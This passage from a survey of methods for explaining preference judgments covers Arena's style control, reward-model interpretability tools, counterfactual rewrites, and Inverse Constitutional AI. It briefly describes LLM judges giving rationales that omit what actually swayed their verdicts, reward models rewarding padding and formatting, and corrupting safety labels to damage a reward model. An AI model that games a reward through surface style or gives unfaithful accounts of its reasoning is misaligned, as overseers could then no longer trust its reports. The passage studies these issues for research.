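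Small samples make the division even less stable. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran two rounds of human voting in October 2026 and used Arena's formula both times. Between the rounds, the coefficient for length rose from 0.17 to 0.39 and the coefficient for bold fell from 0.22 to −0.01. Each fit used only about 800 to 1,100 votes and the margins of error overlap, so voters' tastes may not have changed.

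### Bias or quality

Even if the coefficients were exact, people would still disagree about whether to remove the effect of length from a ranking. Style control removes a bias if long answers impress voters regardless of content, but if better models write longer answers because they explain more, it also removes part of what makes them better.

The two 2024 papers describe the role of length differently. LMSYS calls it a confounder, something that distorts the comparison between models. Dubois and colleagues treat it as an undesirable mediator, a route by which the choice of model affects the vote. Calling the route undesirable is a judgment about what the ranking should measure, which votes can't settle. Length can also accompany quality. LMSYS gives the example of working through a reasoning problem step by step, which makes an answer both longer and better.

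*RSI Arena* reports evidence for both readings. In the study, ten AI agents each trained a language model from the same starting point, and website visitors compared the models' answers without knowing which model wrote each one. The longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes. Its share rose from 57% when the lengths were similar to 81% when one answer was more than 6.7 times as long as the other.

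Style control narrowed the spread of the ten models' ratings from 365 points to 208. The highest-rated model's expected win rate against the lowest-rated one fell from 89% to 77%. Length and formatting were therefore associated with much of the difference between the models' ratings. But the lowest-rated model often gave very short answers, and Huang and colleagues think people preferred complete, detailed ones.

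The agents then received the votes on their own models and had three more days to train them. The lowest-rated model's median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, and its style-controlled deficit against a reference model from Nvidia shrank from 207 points to 35. Since the rating already allowed for length, the new answers were probably better in other ways too. A single coefficient may also correct too little for extremely short answers, since extra length in the French data mattered much more among short answers than among long ones. Another model gained 98 points with no real change in length.

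*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that an answer's length can be a proxy for its quality. Six LLM judges graded answers against a list of criteria. Among answers to the same question, longer ones tended to score higher and usually met more of the criteria. But one group of writers habitually wrote more than twice as much as another, and the two groups' average scores were almost equal, at 0.875 and 0.868.

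If human voters behave similarly, this is a problem for style control. Its length coefficient comes mostly from variation among a model's own answers, where length may reflect completeness. Style control then uses that coefficient to lower the scores of models that are generally wordy. However, Arena's voters may behave differently because, unlike the judges in this study, they have no rubric.

Zilinskas and colleagues found that models that used more formatting had higher ratings in the French votes. The correlation was 0.60, and it fell to 0.46 after style control. This could be because good models format more, or because formatting itself wins votes, since the ratings come from the same votes.

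They also split the models into tiers by rating. An increase of one standard deviation in bold text went with 20.3% higher odds of winning in the bottom tier, 12.2% in the middle and 13.5% at the top. Weaker models may gain more from presentation, but the tiers again depend on the votes. The correlation between each model's change in rating and its average amount of formatting was −0.98. The adjustment lowers the ratings of the models that format most, as intended, but the correlation is not evidence that those models deserved lower ratings.

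For evidence that doesn't depend on votes, the researchers compared the French rankings with seven capability benchmarks, which mostly score answers as right or wrong. The broadest, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many tests and had scores for 38 of the models. Its rank correlation was 0.72 with the raw ranking, 0.70 with the ranking adjusted for formatting and 0.64 with the fully adjusted one. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation with all seven benchmarks, but each drop was small enough to be due to chance. The full adjustment lowered it for six and raised it for the seventh, a coding test that covered ten of the ranked models.

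No ranking adjusted for formatting was clearly closer to these benchmarks, although we would expect the adjustment to bring it closer if formatting only misled voters. This evidence is weak because few models could be matched and some of the most important cases were missing. For example, style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first on Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, but GPT-5.3 was not among the 38 models. Voters may also reasonably value a clear layout that a benchmark ignores.

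Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side and running experiments that vary the formatting but not the content.

### How Arena adjusts its ranking now

Arena already publishes both versions for text, images, search and documents, according to the announcement of its leaderboard dataset. Huang and colleagues report that the style-controlled ranking has been the default since May 2025. Arena's *FAQ* gives the ease of adding features as one reason for using the Bradley–Terry model.

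The same adjustment doesn't suit every kind of prompt. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the site made the ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking the default for search, because style affected votes differently there.

In May 2026 the site added two features to its fit that have nothing to do with the text. It had begun turning some chats with a single model into battles partway through. Voters in these battles favored the answer on the left, and they favored models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. The fit now has a coefficient for each bias. The correction for position is easy to defend, because being on the left doesn't make an answer better. The correction for company is less clear-cut, because a model from the same company might continue the conversation more smoothly.

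### Features that nobody measured

A regression can only give a coefficient to a feature that someone measured. If a model often includes useful caveats and nobody counts them, their effect becomes part of the model's score and perhaps of the coefficient for length.

The AI company Scale AI runs a leaderboard that records how long each answer takes to load. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found that slower answers won more often when length and formatting were held fixed. Scale AI suggests that users associate a longer wait with more careful thought, but adds that the cause could be something it didn't measure. Adjusting for loading time alone moved one version of Claude Opus 4.1, which reasons at length before it answers, from second place to seventh. Arena's four style features do not include loading time, so its coefficients could not have shown this pattern.

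*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 12,249 choices that researchers made between answers to scientific questions. The researchers could look up the cited sources. A one-standard-deviation increase in citation count was associated with a 3.5-point lower chance of winning, while citing a wider variety of sources was associated with a 1.8-point higher chance. Length had no clear effect, so the preference for long answers is not universal. Arena's four features do not include citations, so an analysis limited to them would have missed both associations.

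Analysts can keep adding features, and some use algorithms to propose new ones from the answers themselves. Arena has added a control for sentiment, or how positive an answer sounds, but warns that positive answers may also be better. Each new feature can change the coefficients of those already in the fit, as adding length changed the coefficient for lists.

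## The view that the reward model can be examined from inside

Some researchers study the reward model itself to find out why one answer is preferred to another, because they can test it in ways they can't test past voters. They can delete a caveat from an answer and have the model score the new version, and repeat this with as many edits as they like, but they can't ask last year's voters to choose again. Anyone who has the model's weights can also read every number in its calculation.

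Proponents argue that a language model picks up the preferences of the reward model used to train it. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) used an open reward model called GRM to pick the best and worst of five answers to each of 60,000 prompts, then trained Google's Gemma-2-9b-it on these picks. Gemma's answers to a set of test questions then averaged 21.2 bold markers, up from 14.8. To find out why, a developer would have to examine GRM, regardless of what the people behind its training labels thought of bold text.

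But the features that raise a reward model's score may differ from those that led annotators to prefer an answer. If annotators favor caveats, which make answers longer, a reward model trained on their labels might respond only to length, and only a test on people could reveal the difference.

### Splitting the reward into parts

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, presents a software library for looking inside reward models. It starts from the last step of the calculation, where the network's final internal state, a list h of several thousand numbers, becomes one reward. The network multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

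r = w · h + b

Each layer of the network adds its output to a running total, and h is that total after the last layer. The reward therefore splits into one contribution per layer. Suppose h is (4, 1), the weights are (0.5, −1) and b is zero, so the reward is 0.5 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 1. If one layer supplied (3, 0) and another (1, 1), they contributed 1.5 and −0.5 to the reward.

Nadaf applied this to two open reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and ArmoRM, with about 695 response pairs each. Both models have 32 layers, each with an attention component, which moves information between words, and an MLP, which processes the information at each word. Applying w to the running total after each layer shows how early the preferred answer pulls ahead. The gap between the two answers reached half its final size about 90% of the way through Skywork and, on average, 64% to 78% of the way through ArmoRM.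 In both models, the last MLP was almost always among the ten largest contributors.

A component can contribute a lot to the reward without affecting which answer wins. Patching tests whether a component has an effect. The researcher runs the model on the preferred answer, replaces one component's output with its output for the rejected answer, and runs the rest of the calculation. A large change in the reward means the component mattered. For one pair of answers in Skywork, the last three MLPs made the largest contributions, at 5.6, 1.9 and 0.9 points, but patching them had almost no effect. Patching the first MLP changed the reward by 30 points. Across all 64 components, the rank correlation between contribution and patching effect averaged −0.26 in Skywork and −0.03 in ArmoRM.

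Nadaf concludes that contributions are useful for exploration but can't support causal claims. Each average comes from only three response pairs, so the evidence is weak. It is also unclear why the two measures disagree. Nadaf suggests that parallel paths in the network compensate when a late component changes, but no layer comes after the last MLP to compensate for it. Perhaps the last MLP adds about the same amount to both answers' rewards, so swapping its outputs makes little difference. The large effect of the first MLP is also hard to interpret. Every later layer works from its output, so replacing that output may garble the text for all of them.

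Even a reliable map of components would show only where the calculation happens, so Nadaf also looked for directions in the internal state that correspond to concepts, by comparing the states for texts that differ in one respect, such as how much they hedge. In Skywork, all six concepts tested pointed partly along w, the direction of higher reward, and adding any of them to the internal state raised the reward. Two of the six were confidence and hedging, which are close to opposites, so at least one of the directions probably captures something other than its name, such as polish. The effect of adding a direction was always about 2.9 times its alignment with w, so measuring the effect adds little to measuring the alignment.

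### Naming the parts

A single number in a network's internal state rarely stands for anything that people can name. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses the state x as a much longer list of features, z, of which only a few are active for any one text. In the common TopK version, an encoder computes a value for every feature and keeps the K largest, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from them:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

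x̂ = W_dec z + b

Training adjusts the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the vector b to make x̂ as close to x as possible. A person or language model then reads the texts that activate a feature and describes what they have in common. Early work applied this method to language models such as GPT-2, and in 2024 researchers extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet. The method also works on numerical summaries of the answers themselves, without a reward model.

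Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built such features into a reward model called SARM. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of Llama 3, discarded all later layers, and made the reward a weighted sum of the features:

r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M

The largest version has 65,536 features, of which 192 can be active at a time. After training it on about 80,000 response pairs, the researchers asked GPT-4o to describe the features. A feature that GPT-4o linked to calculations and programming had a weight of +0.00080, and one that it linked to harmful or illegal advice had a weight of −0.00088.

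This design avoids part of the problem that Nadaf found. The reward is a sum computed directly from the features, so removing a feature's term would lower the reward by exactly that feature's contribution. The feature descriptions are less reliable. GPT-4o labelled one feature as communication, privacy and ethical considerations and listed no clear exceptions, but one of the texts that activated it was a stock closing line inviting further questions.

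Zhang and colleagues also changed the weight of the feature most closely tied to safety. Rewards for safe answers to safety-related prompts rose, and other rewards barely moved. The design guarantees part of this result, because a weight only affects answers in which its feature is active. But the experiment also adds evidence that the feature is active mainly in safe answers.

SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, compared with 71.8 for a larger Skywork model without such features. Replacing SARM's trained encoder with a random one of the same size lowered its score to 68.4. A reward model can therefore use these features without losing accuracy. But up to 192 features contribute to each reward, and many have no description because they are rarely active, so a short list of named reasons will usually leave out some of what contributed.

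Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, instead applied a sparse autoencoder to ordinary reward models, which they had trained on about 102,000 safety-related response pairs. For each of 16,384 features, they compared its total activity in chosen answers, h⁺, with its total activity in rejected answers, h⁻:

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

The constant C keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o rated the safety relevance of the highest-ranked features from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept the 32 that got a 5. In a check on 500 random features, GPT-4o and human raters gave the same rating more than 80% of the time.

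The descriptions of these features can also mislead. The top-ranked feature had an s of 0.59, so it was more active in the chosen answers, which should be the safer ones. Yet GPT-4o described it as representing content that engages in or promotes harmful or discriminatory material. The feature may respond to harm as a topic, which also comes up when a model refuses a request.

Shi and colleagues used the 32 features to rank response pairs by how much safer the chosen answer looked than the rejected one. They removed the bottom 4% and trained a new reward model on the rest. For the larger of their two models, the safety score on RewardBench rose from 94.9 to 96.5. Removing 4% at random gave 94.3, and removing pairs by the gap between the two responses' rewards gave 94.5. The features therefore held useful information that the reward alone did not. An attacker could also use the ranking, because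 corrupting the labels of the highest-ranked pairs damaged the model's safety judgments.

Removing a pair treats its label as a mistake, but the annotator may have had a good reason to choose the answer that looked less safe, for example because the other was a needless refusal. The reward model's features can flag the disagreement, but someone has to read the pair to decide whether the label was wrong.

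### Editing the answer

Researchers can also test a reward model without looking inside it, by changing one attribute of an answer and comparing the rewards. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, give a formal definition of what such a test should measure. Let Y(1) be an answer with the attribute and Y(0) an answer that is identical except that it lacks the attribute. The attribute's average causal effect on the reward R is

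ATE = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))]

where X is the prompt and E stands for the average over a dataset. ATE is short for average treatment effect, a term from statistics.

A simpler method is to take the average reward of answers that have the attribute and subtract the average for those that don't. As with the formatting features in a win rate, this mixes the effects of attributes that occur together. If negative film reviews contain more typos than positive ones, the measured effect of negativity will include the penalty for typos.

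Asking a language model to reverse the attribute and change nothing else doesn't reliably avoid this, because language models make other changes too. Reber and colleagues show this with an attribute that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. One review full of typos began "It wsa great to see" and got a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o's rewrite began "Great to see" and got −5.6. Starting with a vowel therefore appeared to lower the reward by 2 points, but GPT-4o had also corrected the typos.

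RATE's solution is to rewrite the text a second time. GPT-4o turned its own version back into one that starts with a vowel, "It was great to see", which also got −5.6. Both rewrites are free of typos, so comparing them gives the correct effect of zero. If Re(y, w) is a rewrite of answer y that gives the attribute the value w, the estimate for an answer that starts with the attribute is

R(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(x, Re(y, 0))

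For an answer without the attribute, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it. RATE averages these differences over the dataset. It can also average the two groups separately, because making a helpful answer unhelpful may change the reward by a different amount than making an unhelpful one helpful.

Reber and colleagues tested the method by adding typos only to reviews that start with a vowel. As they added more typos, the estimated effect of the vowel grew under both the simple comparison and the single rewrite, but stayed close to zero under the double rewrite.

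Reber and colleagues prove that the errors cancel on average if the rewriter's unintended changes are equally likely in both directions and their effect on the reward doesn't depend on the attribute. Either assumption can fail. Suppose a rewriter adds a friendly opening whenever it lengthens an answer, but never when it shortens one. The effect of friendliness on the reward would then look like an effect of length, even with two rewrites.

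Reber and colleagues found much smaller effects of length, complexity and helpfulness on popular reward models with RATE than with the simple comparison. They suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artifact of simple comparisons. Kim, Oh and Lee instead describe the bias as common in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, and they train reward models on edited pairs that separate an answer's content from its wordiness.

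Results for FsfairX, one of the reward models that Reber and colleagues tested, suggest that both could be partly right. Shinoda and colleagues found that FsfairX picked the better of two answers 95% of the time when the better one was longer, but only 78% when it was shorter. Subtracting a small penalty for each character raised the 78% to 85% and lowered the 95% only to 93%. So FsfairX tended to err in favor of long answers. But it might be responding to details that long answers tend to include, so padding an answer wouldn't necessarily raise its reward.

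Shinoda and colleagues then tried to remove the reward models' preferences for length, paragraph breaks, words repeated from the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text by changing the models' neurons. For each feature, they found the neurons whose activity correlated most strongly with it and fixed them at their median values. In GRM they fixed 1.7% of the neurons, and the share of comparisons in which GRM favored the longer answer fell from 54.9% to 51.7%. In FsfairX they fixed less than 0.1%, and the share hardly changed, from 63.2% to 63.4%. They think they changed too few neurons in FsfairX. They also chose the neurons by correlation, so those neurons may track length without making the reward depend on it.

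### Testing proposed reasons

RATE needs someone to name the attribute first. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) explains a reward model's individual choices by editing responses along a preset list of attributes, such as clarity. The list can miss attributes that affect those choices but that nobody thought to include.

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to suggest, in its own words, why a reward model scored one answer above another. It reads both answers and names behaviors that are more pronounced in the higher-scoring one. A second language model then adds each behavior to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A suggestion passes if the first edit raises the reward and the second lowers it. They used suggestions that passed as good examples for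 further training and those that failed as bad ones.

They tested the trained explainers on 300 new response pairs, with three suggestions for each pair. For FsfairX, 48.4% of the best explainer's suggestions passed in both directions, compared with 35.6% for GPT-4o without this training and 21.1% for the preset attributes of Jiang and colleagues. An LLM judge gave the best explainer's suggestions an average quality score of 1.65 out of 2, although more than half of them failed at least one of the two edits. A plausible description of how two answers differ is therefore weak evidence about what the reward model responds to.

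Requiring both edits guards against a rewriter that improves every text, because it would pass the first test and fail the second. But each edit is a single rewrite and can change more than the behavior being tested. For a prompt about why cattle can fly, the suggested reason for the preference was that the better answer responded directly before giving context. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the worse answer raised its reward from 0.3 to 3.0. However, the worse answer was muddled and at one point suggested that cattle have wings, so the new sentence made the correct answer clearer as well as making the response more direct.

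He and colleagues also used the suggestions to look for preferences that have little to do with quality. From 50 response pairs scored by a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B, they identified six, including preferences for padding, formal wording and precise statements of uncertainty. They added such behaviors to rejected answers and trained three reward models to still prefer the original chosen answers. One of them, FsfairX, improved from 70.2 to 77.8 on a test of resistance to such tricks. Training it on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised its score to 74.8, about 3 points less. The gap was 2.5 points for RM-Mistral-7B and 0.4 for a small Skywork model.

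But an annotator who chose a cautious answer because of its caveat might not call stated uncertainty a trick. Experiments on the reward model can show that it responds to stated uncertainty, but not whether it should.

### Editing the prompt

A researcher can also hold the answer fixed and change the person described in the prompt. For *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in the person's race or gender. They found that a Skywork reward model gave the same answer a higher reward when the prompt described a white or male person.

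That result alone doesn't show that training with the reward model would make a language model treat people differently, because rewards for different prompts have no common scale. Suppose a warm answer and a plain list get rewards of 3 and 2 under one prompt, and 5 and 4 under the other. The warm answer is preferred by the same margin both times, so the shift doesn't affect training methods that compare answers within each prompt. If the rewards under the second prompt were 5 and 6 instead, the language model would learn to give the first person the warm answer and the second person the plain list.

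The shift that Demir and colleagues found was larger for answers that a language model had written for the white or male version of the prompt, so the gaps between answers changed too. To compare answers to the two versions fairly, the researchers swap the demographic words in one set of answers and score both sets under the same prompt, which cancels out any shift that the prompt gives to all answers. These results don't show that the annotators had the same preference, since the reward model could have picked it up from the language model it was built on.

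### Reward models that come with an explanation

Some developers design reward models to give reasons along with the reward. The open model ArmoRM computes 19 separate scores for named objectives, and a second network reads the prompt and decides how much each score should count. The reward is a weighted sum:

r(x, y) = g₁(x) r₁(x, y) + … + g₁₉(x) r₁₉(x, y)

Suppose only two objectives have weight for a prompt, helpfulness at 0.7 and correctness at 0.3. Answer A scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.4 for correctness, and answer B scores 0.6 and 0.9. B wins by 0.69 to 0.68 because of its higher correctness score. If the weights were 0.8 and 0.2, A would win by 0.72 to 0.66. The weights and scores fully account for the verdict, so a developer can see which objective decided it.

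But each named score is the output of the same kind of network as an ordinary reward. A high helpfulness score might come from useful content or from bold headings, and a developer can't tell which from the name. A network also sets the weights, so the developer might want to know why correctness counted for so little on this prompt. In Nadaf's small tests, ArmoRM favored confident wording and heavier formatting, while Skywork penalized both. Each result rests on only two pairs of answers, so the tests mainly show that a reward model with named objectives can still have such preferences. Named scores are also expensive, as Zhang and colleagues point out, because annotators have to rate answers on several scales instead of choosing the better one.

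Generative reward models and many LLM judges write a rationale before giving a verdict. The verdict can follow from the rationale even when the rationale omits what actually affected the verdict, much as an annotator who cites a caveat may have chosen the answer for its length.

Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, tested this with language models that judge recordings of speech. Earlier work had found that such a judge's verdicts usually match its stated reasons. Huo and colleagues altered one property of a recording at a time and checked whether the judges' preferences changed and whether their rationales mentioned the alteration. In one experiment, the two recordings were identical except that one was 6 decibels louder. If volume made no difference, the louder one would win half the time. The five judges that compared recordings preferred the louder one 58%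 of the time on average, counting each tie as half a win, and all five favored it.

The judges also preferred wordier versions of the same sentences 71% of the time. Human listeners did so 55% of the time, too close to even to show a clear preference. Playing the short version twice or padding it with silence did not make it win, so the judges were not simply responding to the length of the recording.

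The rationales rarely mentioned the property the researchers changed, even when the change affected the verdict. They used the same few terms for very different recordings. Huo and colleagues searched for mentions using prepared word lists, which could miss unusual phrasings. But other explanations are unlikely in the volume experiment, because the recordings differed only in volume. A rationale that called one more natural was at best describing an effect of its volume.

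Human listeners shared the machine judges' preference for the louder recording, choosing it 61% of the time, but Huo and colleagues argue that volume is not valid evidence of better speech. A developer who read only the judges' rationales might conclude that the winning system produced better speech, when its output was only louder.

Judges of written answers may give more accurate rationales than judges of speech, and researchers could test those rationales in the same way. For example, if padding the losing answer changes the verdict, the new rationale should mention length.

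## The view that preferences should be restated as written rules

A judge's rationale covers only the choice it accompanies. A general rule, such as "select the more concise response", applies to many response pairs, so a researcher can count how often it matches the annotator's choice. Findeis and colleagues, who think scores cannot explain choices, therefore try to compress a set of preference labels into a short list of rules.

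Findeis and colleagues call this Inverse Constitutional AI because it reverses Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic published in 2022. In Constitutional AI, developers write a constitution, and a language model criticizes and revises its own answers to comply with it. A language model then uses the constitution to choose between answers, and developers train on those choices instead of human ones. Findeis and colleagues start with the choices and look for the constitution, whose rules they call principles.

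Let p stand for the original labels, c for a constitution, and M(c) for the choices that a language model M makes after reading c. The task is to find

argmax_c agreement(p, M(c)), with |c| ≤ n

The best constitution is the set of at most n principles that leads the model to reproduce the largest share of the original labels. This share is called its reconstruction accuracy. The limit on length is essential because a list with a separate rule for every pair could reproduce every label without explaining why any response was preferred.

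Reconstruction accuracy can be high because the principles capture a regularity in the labels, or because the model already tends to favor the same responses as the annotators, even without the principles. Much of the experimental work goes into distinguishing these two explanations.

### One response pair through the five steps

No computer can try every possible list of sentences, so the algorithm has a language model guess at principles and then checks the guesses. One of Findeis and colleagues' own test sets for the algorithm has 30 response pairs, ten for each of three known rules, one of which is to prefer cats to dogs. In one pair, the prompt asks for a funny short story about a human and their pet. In answer A, Tom plays hide-and-seek with his cat, which ends up on top of the refrigerator, knocking down plates. In answer B, a dog drags Dave through the park after a squirrel and then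 lies down in a puddle. Answer A is labeled the winner.

The algorithm first gives a language model both stories and the label, and prompts it for rules of ten words or fewer that might explain the choice. The model could generate a rule to select the response that "features a cat as the pet", or one that "involves a humorous pet-owner interaction". Both appear in a constitution that the algorithm produced for this test set. The model might also generate a rule that fits only this pair, such as selecting the response that mentions a refrigerator. The algorithm uses two prompts for this step because a single prompt rarely produced both rules that favor merits and rules that favor faults. One prompt is neutral, and the other tells the model that the annotator was looking for bad answers.

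The second step is to cluster the rules, because the other nine pairs about pets will produce many near-copies of the cat rule. An embedding model turns each rule into a list of numbers, so that rules with similar meanings get similar numbers, and a standard procedure called k-means sorts the rules into k groups. The order of the two steps, writing rules and then clustering them, matters. Kostolansky (2024), in an MIT thesis also titled *Inverse Constitutional AI*, clustered the response pairs first and then wrote principles for each cluster. The clusters followed conversation topics instead of the preferences, and Kostolansky concluded that the approach had failed to extract a constitution.

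In the third step, the algorithm picks one rule at random from each cluster and discards the rest. Suppose the three rules about cats, humor and refrigerators all survive.

A language model then tests the rules. It reads the two stories again, without the label, and decides whether each rule favors A, favors B or doesn't apply. The cat rule favors A, which is correct. The humor rule could favor either story, since both are meant to be funny. The model does the same for the other 29 pairs. The cat rule should apply to the ten pairs about pets and be right about all of them, but it shouldn't apply to the other twenty, which are about T-shirts and ice cream. Suppose the humor rule also applies to ten pairs and is right about six, while the refrigerator rule applies only to this pair of stories.

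In the last step, the algorithm drops any rule that applies to less than 10% of pairs, which removes the refrigerator rule. It ranks the others by the number of labels each gets right minus the number it gets wrong. The cat rule scores 10 and the humor rule scores 2. The top n rules become the constitution.

To check the result, an LLM judge reads the constitution and both stories, then chooses one of the stories. Its instructions are to follow the rules and to pick at random if none applies. Here the cat rule should lead it to choose A, as the annotator did. The instructions don't cover cases where two rules conflict.

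### How well the lists reproduce choices

The table compares an LLM judge given the constitution with one given only a general instruction to choose the better answer. Each figure is the share of original labels that the judge reproduced, averaged over six runs. GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge for the synthetic sets and GPT-4o for the others.

| Labels | Test pairs | New pairs? | With constitution | Without |
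|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, arbitrary tastes (such as cats over dogs) | 30 | No | 87% | 38% |
| Synthetic, ordinary tastes (such as polite over rude) | 30 | No | 92% | 100% |
| Synthetic, ordinary tastes reversed | 30 | No | 84% | 0% |
| AlpacaEval, original | 65 | Yes | 68% | 73% |
| AlpacaEval, reversed | 65 | Yes | 66% | 27% |
| AlpacaEval, reversed, larger set | 324 | Yes | 61% | 34% |
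| Arena, first user | 12 | No | 93% | 83% |
| Arena, second user | 9 | No | 94% | 89% |
| PRISM, group A | 30 | No | 77% | 58% |
| PRISM, group B | 80 | No | 61% | 57% |

The set with arbitrary tastes is a fair test of whether the algorithm can find a rule that the judge would not have followed anyway. Findeis and colleagues list one of the three rules as preferring green to blue, but the constitutions they publish for this set favor blue. The best one has two principles favoring blue and reproduced 29 of the 30 labels, which is very unlikely if ten labels favored green. The algorithm apparently recovered the rule that was in the data, and the description of the data seems to be wrong.

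With real annotators, nobody knows the true rules. AlpacaEval's labels also match GPT-4o's own preferences so closely that a constitution has little to add, and on the original labels it made the judge slightly less accurate. Findeis and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o focused on the short list of principles and neglected subtler considerations. Because the original labels left little room for improvement, they also reversed every label, so that the answer people had rejected counted as the winner. The constitution then raised the judge's accuracy from 27%, well below chance, to 66%. On the larger set, where the principles came from 324 labels and the test used another 324, accuracy rose from 34% to 61%.

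This is good evidence that the lists carry information from the labels to the judge, but that information may be quite crude. In the smaller test, reversing every choice the judge made without a constitution would have matched 72% of the reversed labels, more than the judge matched with one. One typical constitution for these labels favors answers that contain "incorrect or nonsensical logic", lack depth, or end abruptly. Findeis and colleagues think a few such rules may prompt the model to adopt an "opposite persona" that prefers worse answers in general, even on pairs that no rule covers. In that case, much of the gain would come from telling the judge that bad answers win, and the wording of each principle would matter less. The effect also depends on the judge, since GPT-3.5-Turbo reproduced only 39% of the labels in the smaller reversed test when given the same constitutions.

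The results for the two Arena users are much weaker. The gain from 83% to 93% for the first user is about one vote out of twelve, and the gain for the second is half a vote out of nine. The researchers had too few votes to set any aside, so they tested the principles on the same votes used to generate them. Some of the principles barely generalize, such as a rule about "the historical timeline of The Beatles" in one of the first user's lists.

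The PRISM experiment comes closest to examining why people prefer a particular model. PRISM is a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics with annotators from many countries. Annotators born in one region (group A) had ranked Mistral-7B higher than other annotators did, and those born in another region (group B) had ranked Llama-2-7B lower. The researchers took 30 pairs in which group A chose Mistral and 80 in which group B rejected Llama, and extracted constitutions from each set. Rules favoring concise answers without redundancy recur in group A's constitutions. Group B's rules are more varied and often favor more detail. Each group's constitution predicted the other group's labels poorly, with 50% accuracy for group A's and 38% for group B's.

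Conciseness is a plausible reason for group A's preference, but it is hard to be sure because the researchers selected only pairs that Mistral won, 30 in all. A rule that merely describes how Mistral's answers differ from other models' would reproduce the labels well, whether or not group A cared about that difference. Testing the rule on pairs in which the same people rejected Mistral would help, because a real preference for concise answers should predict some of those choices too.

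Findeis and colleagues also removed parts of the algorithm to see which ones mattered. When they replaced testing and filtering with a random selection of rules, reconstruction accuracy fell from 87% to 52% on the arbitrary tastes, from 92% to 69% on the ordinary ones, from 84% to 31% on the reversed ordinary ones, and from 66% to 41% on the reversed AlpacaEval labels. No other removal lowered accuracy as much. Keeping duplicate rules changed the four results by between −7 and +4 points. Using only one prompt to generate rules cut accuracy on the reversed ordinary tastes from 84% to 63%, but made almost no difference on AlpacaEval. A language model's guesses about why someone chose an answer are therefore not worth much until someone has checked them against other choices, as He and colleagues also found when they tested proposed reasons on reward models.

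Longer lists of principles reproduce more of the labels, but the gains shrink as the list grows. On the arbitrary tastes, which follow three rules, one principle reproduced 52% of the labels, three reproduced 75%, five 87% and ten 90%. The algorithm needs more than three principles because it doesn't reliably find a separate one for each rule.

### How much one rule accounts for

A developer may care less about the whole list than about a single suspicious rule. The testing step produces two numbers for each rule, which *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) defines formally. Coverage, which Findeis and colleagues call relevance, is the share of response pairs to which the rule applies. Accuracy is the share of those pairs in which the rule favors the response the annotator chose.

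Neither is enough alone. A rule that is always right but applies to one pair in a thousand explains almost nothing, and neither does a rule that applies everywhere and is right half the time. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, a toolkit for measuring the style and manner of AI models, combine the two into a measure called strength. They start from Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of how far two sets of choices agree beyond chance. Since the order of the two answers is random, chance agreement is 50%, and kappa is (accuracy − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5). Multiplying by coverage gives

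strength = 2 × (accuracy − 0.5) × coverage

Strength runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that annotators tend to choose against the rule. Strength equals the number of labels the rule gets right minus the number it gets wrong, divided by the total number of pairs. The filtering step of Inverse Constitutional AI ranks rules by the same difference, which is equivalent to ranking them by strength.

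To search for biases, Findeis and colleagues generated 400 candidate principles from 1,000 response pairs. They picked out by hand those that looked like undesirable biases and had GPT-4o-mini apply them to 648 pairs from AlpacaEval, 5,115 from Chatbot Arena and 7,490 from PRISM. The table gives the accuracy, coverage and resulting strength of five of these principles.

| Select the response that… | AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
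|---|---|---|---|
| is overly lengthy and lacks brevity | 52.2%, 80.4%, 0.035 | 57.1%, 97.1%, 0.138 | 57.7%, 96.9%, 0.149 |
| provides a numbered list format | 73.4%, 12.2%, 0.057 | 62.3%, 45.5%, 0.112 | 71.6%, 17.7%, 0.076 |
| presents a definitive stance without nuance | 58.6%, 10.8%, 0.019 | 57.1%, 11.4%, 0.016 | 49.1%, 31.2%, −0.006 |
| is overly general and vague | 30.4%, 15.7%, −0.062 | 26.8%, 9.6%, −0.045 | 26.1%, 23.1%, −0.110 |
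| emphasizes neutrality over providing information | 50.0%, 2.2%, 0.000 | 40.8%, 10.2%, −0.019 | 58.0%, 46.2%, 0.074 |

The rule about numbered lists is more accurate on AlpacaEval than on Chatbot Arena, but it accounts for a larger share of the choices on Chatbot Arena because it applies to a larger share of the pairs there. Its strength is the number of pairs it gets right minus the number it gets wrong, divided by all pairs. On AlpacaEval, it applies to 12.2% of the 648 pairs (about 79) and is 73.4% accurate on them. It is right on about 58 and wrong on about 21, so its strength is 37/648, or 0.057. On Chatbot Arena, it applies to 45.5% of the 5,115 pairs (about 2,327) and is 62.3% accurate on them. It is right on about 1,450 and wrong on about 877, so its strength is 573/5,115, or 0.112.

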